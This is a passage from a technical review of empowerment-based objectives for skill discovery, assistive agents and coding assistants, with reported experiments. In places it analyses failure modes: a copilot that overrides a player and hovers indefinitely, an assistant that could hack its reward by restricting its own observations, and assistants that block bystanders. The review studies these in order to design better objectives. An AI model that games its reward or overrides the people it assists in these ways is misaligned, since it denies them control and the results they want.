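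LSD had already done nearly the same thing in 2022. It dropped a penalty equal to the squared length of the change over a whole episode, while the anti-exploration term is approximately the squared length of the change at each step. Both sides therefore remove a penalty on movement from the policy's reward, but they disagree about whether explaining the rest of the method requires a distance.

### How CSF compares

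To test their account, Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method called Contrastive Successor Features (CSF). It trains the representation on the contrastive bound, with the anti-exploration term multiplied by 5, and trains the policy on the product alone. It does not use a Wasserstein distance. They compared it with METRA on the five METRA environments and on Robobin, where a robot arm reaches for and pushes objects, with ten runs each.

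| Environment | Coverage | Reaching given goals | Later tasks using frozen skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | similar | CSF better | CSF better |
| HalfCheetah | similar | similar | similar or slightly worse |
| Quadruped | CSF worse | CSF slightly worse | CSF worse |
| Humanoid | similar | CSF slightly worse | similar or slightly worse |
| Kitchen | similar | CSF slightly worse | not tested |
| Robobin | CSF much better | similar | not tested |

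Overall, the two methods performed about equally well. Neither worked reliably in a game with five connected rooms, where the layout changed between episodes and the agent could see only part of it.

The researchers then changed one component at a time on the Ant. When they gave METRA the contrastive loss, coverage stayed the same. This is the best evidence that METRA doesn't need an explicit Wasserstein constraint. When they put the anti-exploration term back into CSF's reward, CSF failed to discover skills, as described in the previous section.

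They also tried other formulas for matching steps to codes. CSF normally uses the difference between two representations, $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$. Performance collapsed when they instead used a general network to process both states together, and also when they computed the score with either of two standard similarity functions.

The collapse with the general network is hard to explain by the anti-exploration term alone. It may happen because a general network doesn't guarantee that rewards cancel when an agent retraces its steps. When the reward is based on the difference between successive states, the differences add up over an episode, so an agent that steps forward and back gains nothing and can collect a large total only by ending up somewhere else. With a general network, an agent might earn reward repeatedly by jittering in a recognizable way. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

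### Does CSF really do without a distance?

Zheng and colleagues prove that METRA's limit and the contrastive loss are approximately the same. They conclude that METRA is a form of contrastive learning, but one could also conclude that the contrastive loss approximates METRA's limit. If the loss keeps the representation from changing much in a single step, two states can have very different representations only if many steps separate them. CSF would then contain an approximate temporal distance, although no one added it explicitly.

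LSD, CSD and METRA, the three metric-aware methods, all leave the penalty out of the reward, so the penalty can't explain the differences between them. LSD moves only the gripper while CSD pushes the object, and LSD fails on images, while METRA succeeds. The choice of distance is the most obvious reason for these differences, but the methods also enforce their limits in different ways, so the comparisons aren't perfectly controlled.

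The evidence supports parts of both accounts. The reward has to leave out the anti-exploration term, or the agent may learn nothing. Without that term, the skills the agent learns depend largely on the distance built into the representation, whether explicit or implicit.

### Replies and comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), including CSF co-author Eysenbach, offer a third explanation in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, CSF's representation recovers the true state of the environment up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. They credit this to varied skills and to the formula that multiplies differences by codes. In their experiments, a linear map recovered the true states well for three simulated robots with numerical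 states.

They also explain why it matters that CSF aligns the code with the change between consecutive states rather than with each state. If every state's representation had to point in the direction of the code, the representations of consecutive states would have to point in the same or opposite directions. Applying the requirement only to the difference between them keeps consecutive states close together but distinct, and the representation keeps the layout of the environment.

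This explanation supports mutual information less than it may seem to. Reizinger and colleagues say that learning a useful representation generally requires further assumptions beyond estimating mutual information. One of their assumptions is that every step changes the true state by the same distance, which already ties distance to the number of steps.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) at Sungkyunkwan University independently compared METRA and CSF in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, which classes both as metric-aware. They trained a controller to reach goals using frozen skills and ran each experiment four times. With numerical states and a fixed starting point, METRA's skills succeeded 81% of the time and CSF's 50% on the Quadruped. On the Humanoid, METRA's succeeded 52% of the time and CSF's 35%, but CSF's results varied widely between runs. With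 images, METRA was ahead by 60% to 40% on the Quadruped, and the two were level on the Humanoid.

When conditions changed, neither method exceeded 8% with numerical states and random starting points, or 1% on a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions. The group's own method keeps METRA's objective but updates old skill labels during training and removes position information from the policy's input. It reached 55% on the dog with a fixed start, so METRA's failure there seems to come from how it trains rather than its objective.

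The same paper describes a drawback of maximizing temporal distance. The objective stops an ant from merely posing, but it also encourages large movements and so hinders the small, precise ones needed to handle objects. It can therefore keep a robot hand from learning a delicate grip.

Adding a distance between states doesn't always remove the need for human guidance. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that METRA failed on a complex humanoid unless the researchers supplied extra data or restricted the variables in which it searched for new behaviour. The restriction resembles the x-y prior that engineers had used to help DIAYN.

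Most later papers still attribute the benefit to the distance. *SCALAR* (2026) presents Wasserstein measures as a way to get more distinct behaviour than discriminators produce. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) treats the distance as replaceable, with each choice giving a different method. According to *COLLIE* (2026), Euclidean distance favours longer travel, CSD's distance favours rarely visited states, and temporal distance favours states many steps away. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports both METRA's account and the contrastive reinterpretation.

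### What each explanation predicts elsewhere

If the problem comes from the lack of a distance between states, it should appear in any learner that maximizes mutual information, regardless of how the learner estimates that quantity. Fixing it would then require someone to decide which outcomes count as far apart.

If the anti-exploration term is at fault, a learner that uses a contrastive estimate could simply leave the term out of its reward, without anyone having to choose a distance. To predict whether a system would produce trivial differences, one would then first check whether its reward includes the term.

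Leaving out the anti-exploration term can't be enough in every case, though. An older skill-discovery method called VISR also rewards the product of a representation and a code, but it fixes the length of both at 1, so the product can't exceed 1. VISR uses the representation of the current state rather than the change between states, a difference Park and colleagues pointed out in 2022. An agent can therefore get the maximum reward at every step while standing still. With the length fixed and the codes spread evenly in all directions, the anti-exploration term is a constant, so removing it doesn't change which behaviour scores best.

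The simpler remedy therefore works only if the representation is free to spread out, the reward depends on how far the representation has moved, and something stops the network from inflating it without any real change in the world. METRA and CSF meet the last condition by limiting how much the representation can change in one time step. An agent trained this way seeks outcomes that take many steps to reach, but a person may not care about those outcomes more than nearby ones.

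## How assistants estimate and maximize a human's empowerment

Researchers have developed two main methods for training an assistant to increase a person's empowerment. Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), which Du and colleagues introduced in 2020, simulates random futures and measures how varied they are. Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, learns to estimate how well a person's actions predict what happens later. One version of AvE measures how far apart outcomes are, while ESR considers only how distinguishable they are.

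### AvE: empowerment as a bonus

An AvE assistant doesn't know the person's goal. It learns by trial and error from a reward with two parts:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ is the assistant's state and $s_h$ is the person's. The first part covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The second is an estimate of the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ of zero or more.

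Computing empowerment exactly is too slow for an assistant that has to learn while someone is using it, so Du and colleagues used two shortcuts. In a gridworld, they sampled 1,000 trajectories from the current situation and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final states, where a state consists of the positions of the person and some movable blocks. This logarithm equals the true empowerment if the world is deterministic and the sample includes every reachable state.

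Counting distinct final states doesn't work when positions are continuous, because almost every trajectory ends somewhere slightly different. The proxy used in this case is the variance of the final states. In a test on a pendulum, whose empowerment is known, the proxy and the known empowerment were both highest when the pendulum stood upright, and comparatively low when it had too little energy to swing over the top.

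### What the variance proxy rewards

For a single coordinate, variance is half the average squared distance between two final states drawn at random, so the proxy depends on distance, unlike the count. Suppose half of the trajectories end at one point and half at another. The count gives 1 bit whether the points are 1 cm or 10 m apart, but the variance is a million times as large in the second case (25 m²) as in the first (0.25 cm²). An assistant that maximizes variance therefore gains almost nothing by giving a person outcomes a centimetre apart.

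The formula has the opposite weakness, because it can reward an assistant for removing options. Suppose a person in a 10-metre corridor can reach 1,001 evenly spaced points, and the trajectories end at each equally often. The variance is 8.35 m². If an assistant blocks every point except the two ends, the variance rises to 25 m², while the log count of reachable points falls from 9.97 bits to 1 bit. Nobody has reported an assistant doing this.

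Variance also doesn't distinguish the person's influence from chance. It splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid A]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid A)\big]$$

The first term measures how much the average outcome changes with the action sequence A. The second measures how much outcomes vary when the actions stay the same. Gusts of wind that scatter a drone raise the second term, even though they reduce its pilot's control and would lower the mutual information. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes weak noise of the same strength everywhere. Such noise adds the same amount to every state's score, so it doesn't affect which state scores best. If some places are windier than others, the proxy could favour the windy ones.

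### The gridworld test

In the gridworld, a simulated person walks straight towards a goal but can't move the blocks in the way. The assistant can move a block to any adjacent open cell. It sees the person and the blocks, but not the goal. Du and colleagues trapped the person either in a corner with two blocks or in the centre with four, and ran 100 trials with random goals. A trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

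"AvE: Assistance via Empowerment" compares its method with goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the person's goal from their movements. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, 2 candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, 2 candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
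| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| AvE, count of final states | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| AvE, variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited in the next cell, which gave the assistant no further evidence about where they wanted to go. An AvE assistant would move such a block, because that gives the person more places to reach. But AvE was slower than successful goal inference, since it opened up the area without inferring which direction mattered.

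Runs with the variance proxy took more steps than runs with the count in both scenarios. The researchers attribute this to the proxy's inaccuracy, which occasionally led the assistant to block the goal. We can learn little about trivial options from this comparison, because any open cell might have been the goal, so the ability to reach one more cell was never trivial.

The count could include trivial differences because it covers the positions of the blocks. If the sampled trajectories include the assistant's moves, shifting a block in an unused corner creates another final state. If they include only the person's moves, the blocks stay where they are and don't add to the count.

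### Lunar Lander with real people

Du and colleagues then tested the variance proxy with real people in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. The assistant was a copilot that could override the player's controls. It received the lander's position, speed and tilt, and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags.

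The researchers trained one copilot on a reward for landing successfully at the flags and another on the same reward plus an empowerment bonus, so the experiment did not test empowerment alone. To compute the bonus, they simulated 10 random trajectories from the current state and took the variance of the lander's final positions.

The first tests used simulated players with various faults and tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 on the empowerment bonus, of which 0.001 worked best. For a player who took the wrong action 30% of the time, the bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. For a player who only steered sideways, the rate rose from 2.8% to 10.8%. For a player who tended to repeat the previous action, it fell slightly, from 38.4% to 37.3%.

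After 25 practice episodes, twenty people then played 50 episodes with each copilot. The researchers varied the order of the copilots and didn't tell participants how they differed. Participants landed successfully about 17% of the time without the empowerment bonus and 33% with it (p < 0.0001).

The bonus clearly helped people land, but the survey gave weaker evidence that they felt more in control. On a seven-point scale, participants agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 vs. 5.55). They also rated their control over the lander higher (4.7 vs. 3.6), but this difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot made the lander more stable but left them less control over the left and right thrusters.

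### Hovering instead of landing

When the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A lander can reach many places while flying but very few after it lands, so the copilot earns a bonus for each moment of flight and stops earning it once the lander is down.

To simplify, suppose the copilot earns a bonus *b* for each time step in the air and a single reward *L* for landing. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering indefinitely is worth 100*b*. If *L* is smaller than that, the copilot does better by never landing. Since *b* is proportional to the weight $c_{\text{emp}}$, a large enough weight always makes hovering worth more than landing.

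Hovering is a form of overoptimization, but it differs from creating trivial options. The places a hovering lander could reach may be far apart, and the player may care a lot about which one it reaches. But the copilot keeps the choice open and never lets the player make it. Rewarding greater distances between outcomes doesn't prevent this. The variance proxy already did so, and the copilot still hovered.

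*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns of a similar conflict in ordinary life. Having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children.

The hovering copilot also shows that the estimate can be high even when the player has no influence. The bonus depends on where random use of the controls could take the lander from its current state, so it doesn't drop when the copilot ignores the player.

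### ESR: measuring influence under actual behaviour

ESR closes this gap by measuring how much the person's actions affect later states while the assistant behaves as it actually does. Its objective is effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the person's policy, $\pi_R$ is the assistant's, and $s^+$ is again the state a random number of steps later. If a copilot always ignores the player, the player's actions don't help predict later states once the current state is known, so every term is 0.

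The sum gives the assistant a reason to plan ahead, since clearing a path may take several moves before the person gains any influence. When the researchers trained an assistant to maximize only the current term, it did much worse in their gridworld.

Effective empowerment depends on the person's habits. A state in which they always take the same action contributes 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that rationally pursuing a known goal tends to make people predictable in this way, whereas maximizing information requires randomness. A goal-directed person can still have positive effective empowerment if their goals vary and the assistant can't tell which one they are pursuing.

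This dependence on habits can also protect against useless options. The background section described a board of switches that gives a person 9 bits of empowerment, compared with 3.7 bits for real help. A person pursuing one of the four goals never touches the switches, so the board gives 0 bits under actual behaviour. Real help gives 2 bits, because each goal leads to its own outcome. An assistant that maximizes influence under actual behaviour would therefore choose to help. But it would still count trivial differences between the outcomes of actions the person takes.

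Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the two measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal, so none was useless. The average state offered 0.585 bits of empowerment, of which a person pursuing random goals used 0.497. The two measures agreed on the best state in only 57.8% of environments, but the disagreements were usually small. On average, the best state by actual influence was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

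### Mutual information is an average

Mutual information can be written as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the person's actions:

$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a^H}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s^+ \mid s, a^H)\,\big\|\,p(s^+ \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The divergence measures how much an observer's prediction of the future changes when they learn which action the person took. The ESR paper states that mutual information equals the *largest* of these divergences, but this is true only if the person's action probabilities achieve the channel capacity.

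Suppose a person goes left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, and each choice leads to its own outcome. The divergence is 0.15 bits for going left and 3.32 bits for going right. Their weighted average, the mutual information, is 0.47 bits. If the person chose each direction half the time, both divergences and their average would be 1 bit, which is the channel capacity.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct condition, proving that all skills have the same, maximal divergence when both the skills and their probabilities are optimal. Three of the four researchers had also worked on ESR.

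If the maximum were the objective, an assistant could score well by giving one rarely used action a very large effect. With an average, the effects of common actions matter too.

### From three representations to a reward

ESR can't calculate these probabilities directly, because it doesn't know the person's policy. Instead it trains three neural networks, each of which produces a vector:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ represents the current state together with the actions of the assistant and the person.
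- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ represents the current state and the assistant's action, without the person's.
- $\psi(s^+)$ represents a later state.

Training uses InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss. From recorded behaviour, the algorithm takes a batch of N examples. In each, $x_i$ is the output of $\phi$ and $y_i$ is the representation of a state that came later in the same episode. It then adjusts the networks to maximize

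$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i^\top y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j^\top y_i}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true later state among the N in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the true starting point among the N, given a later state. A model that guesses at random gives the right answer a probability of 1/N. The algorithm trains $\phi'$ the same way, with the same $\psi$.

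After ideal training, each product with $\psi$ shows how much more likely a later state *g* has become compared with its overall frequency. Apart from constants,

$$\phi^\top\psi(g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{p(g)}, \qquad \phi'^\top\psi(g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid s, a^R)}{p(g)}$$

The assistant's reward is the difference between the two products, in which the overall frequency $p(g)$ cancels:

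$$r = (\phi - \phi')^\top \psi(g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{p(g \mid s, a^R)} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose a person at a junction is equally likely to turn left or right, and 90% of the time ends up in the room they turned towards. Before the turn, each room has a probability of 0.5. When the person reaches the room they chose, the reward is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.85 bits. When they end up in the other room, it is $\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between the turn and the room. If the assistant blocks one of the doors so that both turns lead to the same room, the reward is 0.

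As in skill discovery based on mutual information, the distance between the rooms doesn't appear in the calculation.

ESR's reward also includes a counterpart of the anti-exploration term that Zheng and colleagues found they had to leave out of the reward for skill discovery. Their term was the logarithm of an average over codes, and ESR's counterpart, $\phi'^\top\psi$, is the logarithm of an average over the person's actions, because $p(g \mid s, a^R)$ is the average of $p(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)$ over the actions the person might take. ESR subtracts this term, so the average reward can't exceed the uncertainty about the person's next action, which is at most 2.32 bits for five actions.

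Leaving out $\phi'$ worked for skill discovery but wouldn't work here, because subtracting it isolates the person's contribution. Without it, the reward would be $\phi^\top\psi$ alone, which can be high when the state and the assistant's own action determine what happens next. An assistant could then get a large reward by steering events itself, even if the person had no influence.

### How ESR performed

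The first test of ESR used a version of the AvE gridworld with 2, 5, 7 or 10 obstacles, with results averaged over 20 runs. With two obstacles, ESR and AvE reached similar rewards, though ESR learned more slowly. With five or more, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. In an ablation, giving the networks the assistant's action helped most when there were many obstacles.

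The next experiment used Overcooked, a cooperative game in which players prepare and deliver dishes. A program trained to imitate recorded play took the place of the person. The table gives the average reward in three kitchen layouts.

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
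| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

AvE scored below random in all three layouts and did especially poorly in Cramped Room, although in Coordination Ring the difference was within the margin of error. The paper attributes AvE's weakness to poor scaling and doesn't isolate a more specific cause. An assistant that stayed out of the way might leave the person freer to move, but it wouldn't pass them any ingredients.

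In Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant learned to wait until the person put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even when a second pot was nearly full. This made the person's choice of pot matter more, though it was probably not the quickest way to finish a dish.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* did not test its method with real people, so the Lunar Lander study remains the only evidence from human users for either method. The paper proves that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the person's average reward, under strong assumptions about their possible goals. ESR has to observe every action the person takes, and it learns by trial and error while interacting with them.

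### Changing what the assistant sees

ESR also assumes that the person and the assistant observe the same state. The researchers warn about an assistant that can "restrict the information in its own observations, which could lead to reward hacking". Reward hacking means scoring well on the formal objective without doing what its designers intended.

They don't describe a mechanism, but one follows from the definition of effective empowerment. Suppose a person always turns left at junction A and right at junction B, and each choice leads to a different room. If the assistant can see which junction the person has reached, it can predict the turn, so the mutual information between the turn and the resulting room, given the junction, is 0.

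Now suppose the assistant looks away, so that both junctions seem equally likely. The assistant can no longer predict the turn, but if it knew the turn, it could infer which room the person will enter. The mutual information rises to 1 bit, even though nothing has changed for the person. It would still be 1 bit if the turns had no effect and each junction always led to its own room, because the assistant could infer the junction from the turn and the room from the junction.

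Unlike hovering and trivial options, this hack changes the measurement without changing the person's choices. A distance between outcomes wouldn't prevent it either, because the two rooms in this example could be any distance apart.

### Why the comparison doesn't settle the question of distance

AvE's proxy depends on distance and ESR's reward doesn't, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for the results to show that using distance makes assistants worse.

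AvE simulates trajectories of random actions over a fixed horizon, and its variance includes noise. ESR learns from experience, using the actions the person actually takes, and rewards only what those actions predict a random number of steps ahead. Any of these differences could explain AvE's low scores.

The distance may also have been a poor choice. Variance in the raw state weights every coordinate equally, but moving an onion one cell may matter more to a cook than walking across the kitchen. A distance based on progress toward the finished dish might have given very different results.

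The experiments measured how much reward a simulated person collected, not how many of the person's options were trivial, so even a large difference in reward wouldn't show whether the assistants had created trivial options. A more controlled test would keep the simulated people, horizon and learning algorithm the same, and change only whether the assistant's reward depends on distance. It would also need an environment where the assistant could create either many minor differences or a few important ones. No such test appears to have been published.

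### Later work on assistants

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to bystanders when an assistant maximizes one user's effective empowerment. They generated 400 small gridworlds, each with a simulated user and bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They estimated empowerment by sampling what would happen over the next three steps. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the assistant left them with less influence than an assistant acting at random would have.

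Assistants that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%. The gap was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, with disempowerment in 96% of layouts under goal inference and 27% under the empowerment objective.

Some empowerment-maximizing assistants blocked the bystander in unexpected ways. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Another experiment rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It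 also significantly reduced the user's reward.

The study didn't test for trivial options, and few could arise in its worlds. Each grid had only 25 cells, and the users' goals kept moving to new positions, so reaching another cell was often useful.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) moves from robots and grids to text, training an assistant to fill in predictable passages and leave the important decisions to the person. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replace mutual information with measures of how well people could attain a wide range of possible goals.

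### Better estimates of the same quantity

Two papers from October 2026 study agents that measure their own empowerment, but the results are also relevant to assistants. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) uses only recorded data to estimate the most influence an agent could achieve. It notes that methods such as ESR measure the influence of the current policy, which may be far below the maximum.

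They also had to deal with small differences between outcomes. Suppose an agent has K equally likely skills in a deterministic world with continuous positions. If no two skills' paths share a state after the start, the mutual information is $\gamma \log K$, however close together the paths are. (The factor γ appears because the "later" state is sometimes the starting state, which reveals nothing about the skill.)

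Garg and colleagues therefore add a fixed amount of random noise to the agent's actions. Nearby paths then overlap, so the estimate depends on how far apart the paths are. This is simpler than choosing a distance between outcomes, but it stops helping once the paths can be reliably told apart despite the noise. For an assistant, the noise would also have to be large enough to blur differences the person doesn't care about, but small enough to preserve slight differences the person does care about.

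Ji and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily severe. For any number of skills n and any small distance ε, there is a world with continuous states where an agent can learn n distinct skills whose outcomes all lie within ε of one another. Empowerment grows without limit as the number of skills increases.

Yet the choice between those skills can be worth almost nothing. Suppose a person's reward changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between outcomes. If all outcomes lie within a ball of radius ε, the best is worth at most 2*L*ε more than the worst. The bound shrinks to zero with ε, even as the number of bits grows. The proof shows that this is possible in a specially constructed world. An assistant would still have to be able to create such outcomes, and under ESR's objective the person would also have to take the actions that lead to them.

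## Empowerment objectives for language-model assistants

Ji and colleagues had to construct a special world to show that many distinguishable outcomes can lie close together. Such outcomes are everywhere in program text, because a programmer can give a variable hundreds of different names without changing what the program does. Researchers have tested an empowerment-based language-model assistant for coding with real users, using the Empower method from *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*.

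### How Empower decides where to stop

Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Empower trains an assistant to end its suggestion before that point. The method needs only finished text, not ratings or records of which suggestions people accepted.

The method cuts a finished program at a random place. A language model reads the part before the cut and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole continuation. Empower selects the longest continuation for which

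$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next *i* tokens, and η is a threshold in bits. The assistant then learns to produce the selected text and stop.

Suppose a programmer has typed "for i in", and the model assigns probabilities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.5 to the next three tokens, "range", "(" and "n". The running product is 0.97, then 0.96, then 0.48. With η = 0.32, the product has to stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest "range(" and leave the number of repetitions to the programmer.

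The selection can also end because small uncertainties accumulate. If every token has a probability of 0.99, it ends after 22 tokens, even though none of them involved a real decision.

The probabilities come from the assistant before training. It isn't shown the problem the programmer is solving, so some of its uncertainty is about the programmer's goal. The method could use human-written text, but the researchers trained on programs written by language models, with one attempt at each of 4,138 competition problems.

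### How far this is from mutual information

What Empower maximizes is the probability of the selected text, as ordinary fine-tuning does. Empowerment only guides how much text to select. The paper starts from the effective empowerment of the person's next token, $\ell^H_{n+1}$, with respect to later text $\ell^+$:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

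If the next token is predictable, its entropy is low, so writing it gives the person little influence and the assistant might as well write it for them. Empower estimates the entropy from a single sample, as the negative log probability of the token that appeared, and sums these estimates over the continuation.

ESR rewards the assistant for raising the person's influence over all future steps. Empower removes the future steps by setting the discount factor to 0, and it never measures whether the person has more influence after a suggestion. It assumes that removing predictable typing will leave the person with more important choices.

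In this setting, every unpredictable token counts as influence, whatever it does, although the inequality alone would allow such a token to have little influence. The simulated programmers could add text but not delete any, so each token they wrote remained in every later version of the program. Anyone who sees the later program can read off the token, so the subtracted term is 0 and the mutual information equals the entropy.

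Channel capacity, the original definition of empowerment, would be even less useful here. A person can type any token at any point, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the one-step capacity is $\log_2 100{,}000$, or 16.6 bits, whatever the assistant suggests.

### Results with simulated programmers

The researchers tested Empower on 554 programming competition problems from LiveCodeBench. A language model played the programmer. It accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to 10 tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds.

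Some baselines fine-tuned the assistant on the same programs but set the length to the next 10 tokens, the next 20, or a random number up to 30. These are the best test of the stopping rule because little else differs. Other baselines used the assistant without fine-tuning, with or without a limit on length. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best fine-tuned baseline | Best untrained baseline |
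|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Empower did best in every row, but its lead over the untrained Qwen3-8B was within the margin of error when Llama-3.3-70B was the programmer. The results don't include a programmer working alone, so they can't show how much any of the assistants helped.

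The 2025 abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the paper's tables don't support that average. The six improvements over fine-tuning on the next 20 tokens range from 31% to 191% and average about 107%. The ICML 2026 abstract omits the 192% figure.

### The study with 18 people

Eighteen participants each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without an assistant, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One used Empower, and the other was untrained and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The researchers chose this pair after a pilot study in which people tended to prefer Empower with η = 4. At that setting, a continuation only needs a probability above 1/16.

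Most participants (78%) chose Empower as the assistant they would enjoy using more (p = 0.015). This p-value matches a one-sided test in which 14 of 18 people chose Empower, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. Most participants (61%) also favored Empower on relevance, but this result wasn't significant (p = 0.24).

| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
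| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower (p = 0.0002), but people rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, each person accepted about 17, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. Shorter suggestions also leave people less to delete.

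The study is good evidence that people liked an assistant that interrupted and guessed less. It's weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because the other assistant had no fine-tuning. The researchers didn't measure whether participants' choices had more influence on their programs.

### Estimating the empowerment of agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates mutual information for an agent's actions rather than a person's. The aim was to evaluate agents without writing tasks for them. The estimator, EELMA, uses records of what the agent observed, what it did and what it observed later.

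A pretrained text encoder turns each piece of text into a vector, called an embedding. EELMA uses these embeddings to make a contrastive estimate of the agent's influence, the same way ESR does for a person's. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with effective empowerment in two text-based games where the researchers could calculate it directly.

They then compared the estimates with task performance in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, using four models from 2024 and 2025. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three types of site, but there was no clear relationship on the shopping site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached at most 0.16.

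The estimates also helped identify some important actions. When an agent had to find a password and log in, entering a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, compared with −0.112 for an invalid one. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative figure reflects estimation error.

The most relevant failure occurred in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. On retail tasks, where the agents succeeded only 3–7% of the time, the smaller models received higher empowerment estimates than the largest. The smaller models made many kinds of invalid tool calls, which produced different error messages. Knowing the action therefore made the outcome easier to predict, although none of these outcomes helped the customer.

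These error messages are close to trivial options, and they appeared without any training to increase empowerment. Song and colleagues trained the estimator but left training an agent to maximize its output for future work. It is unknown whether such training would make the error messages more common.

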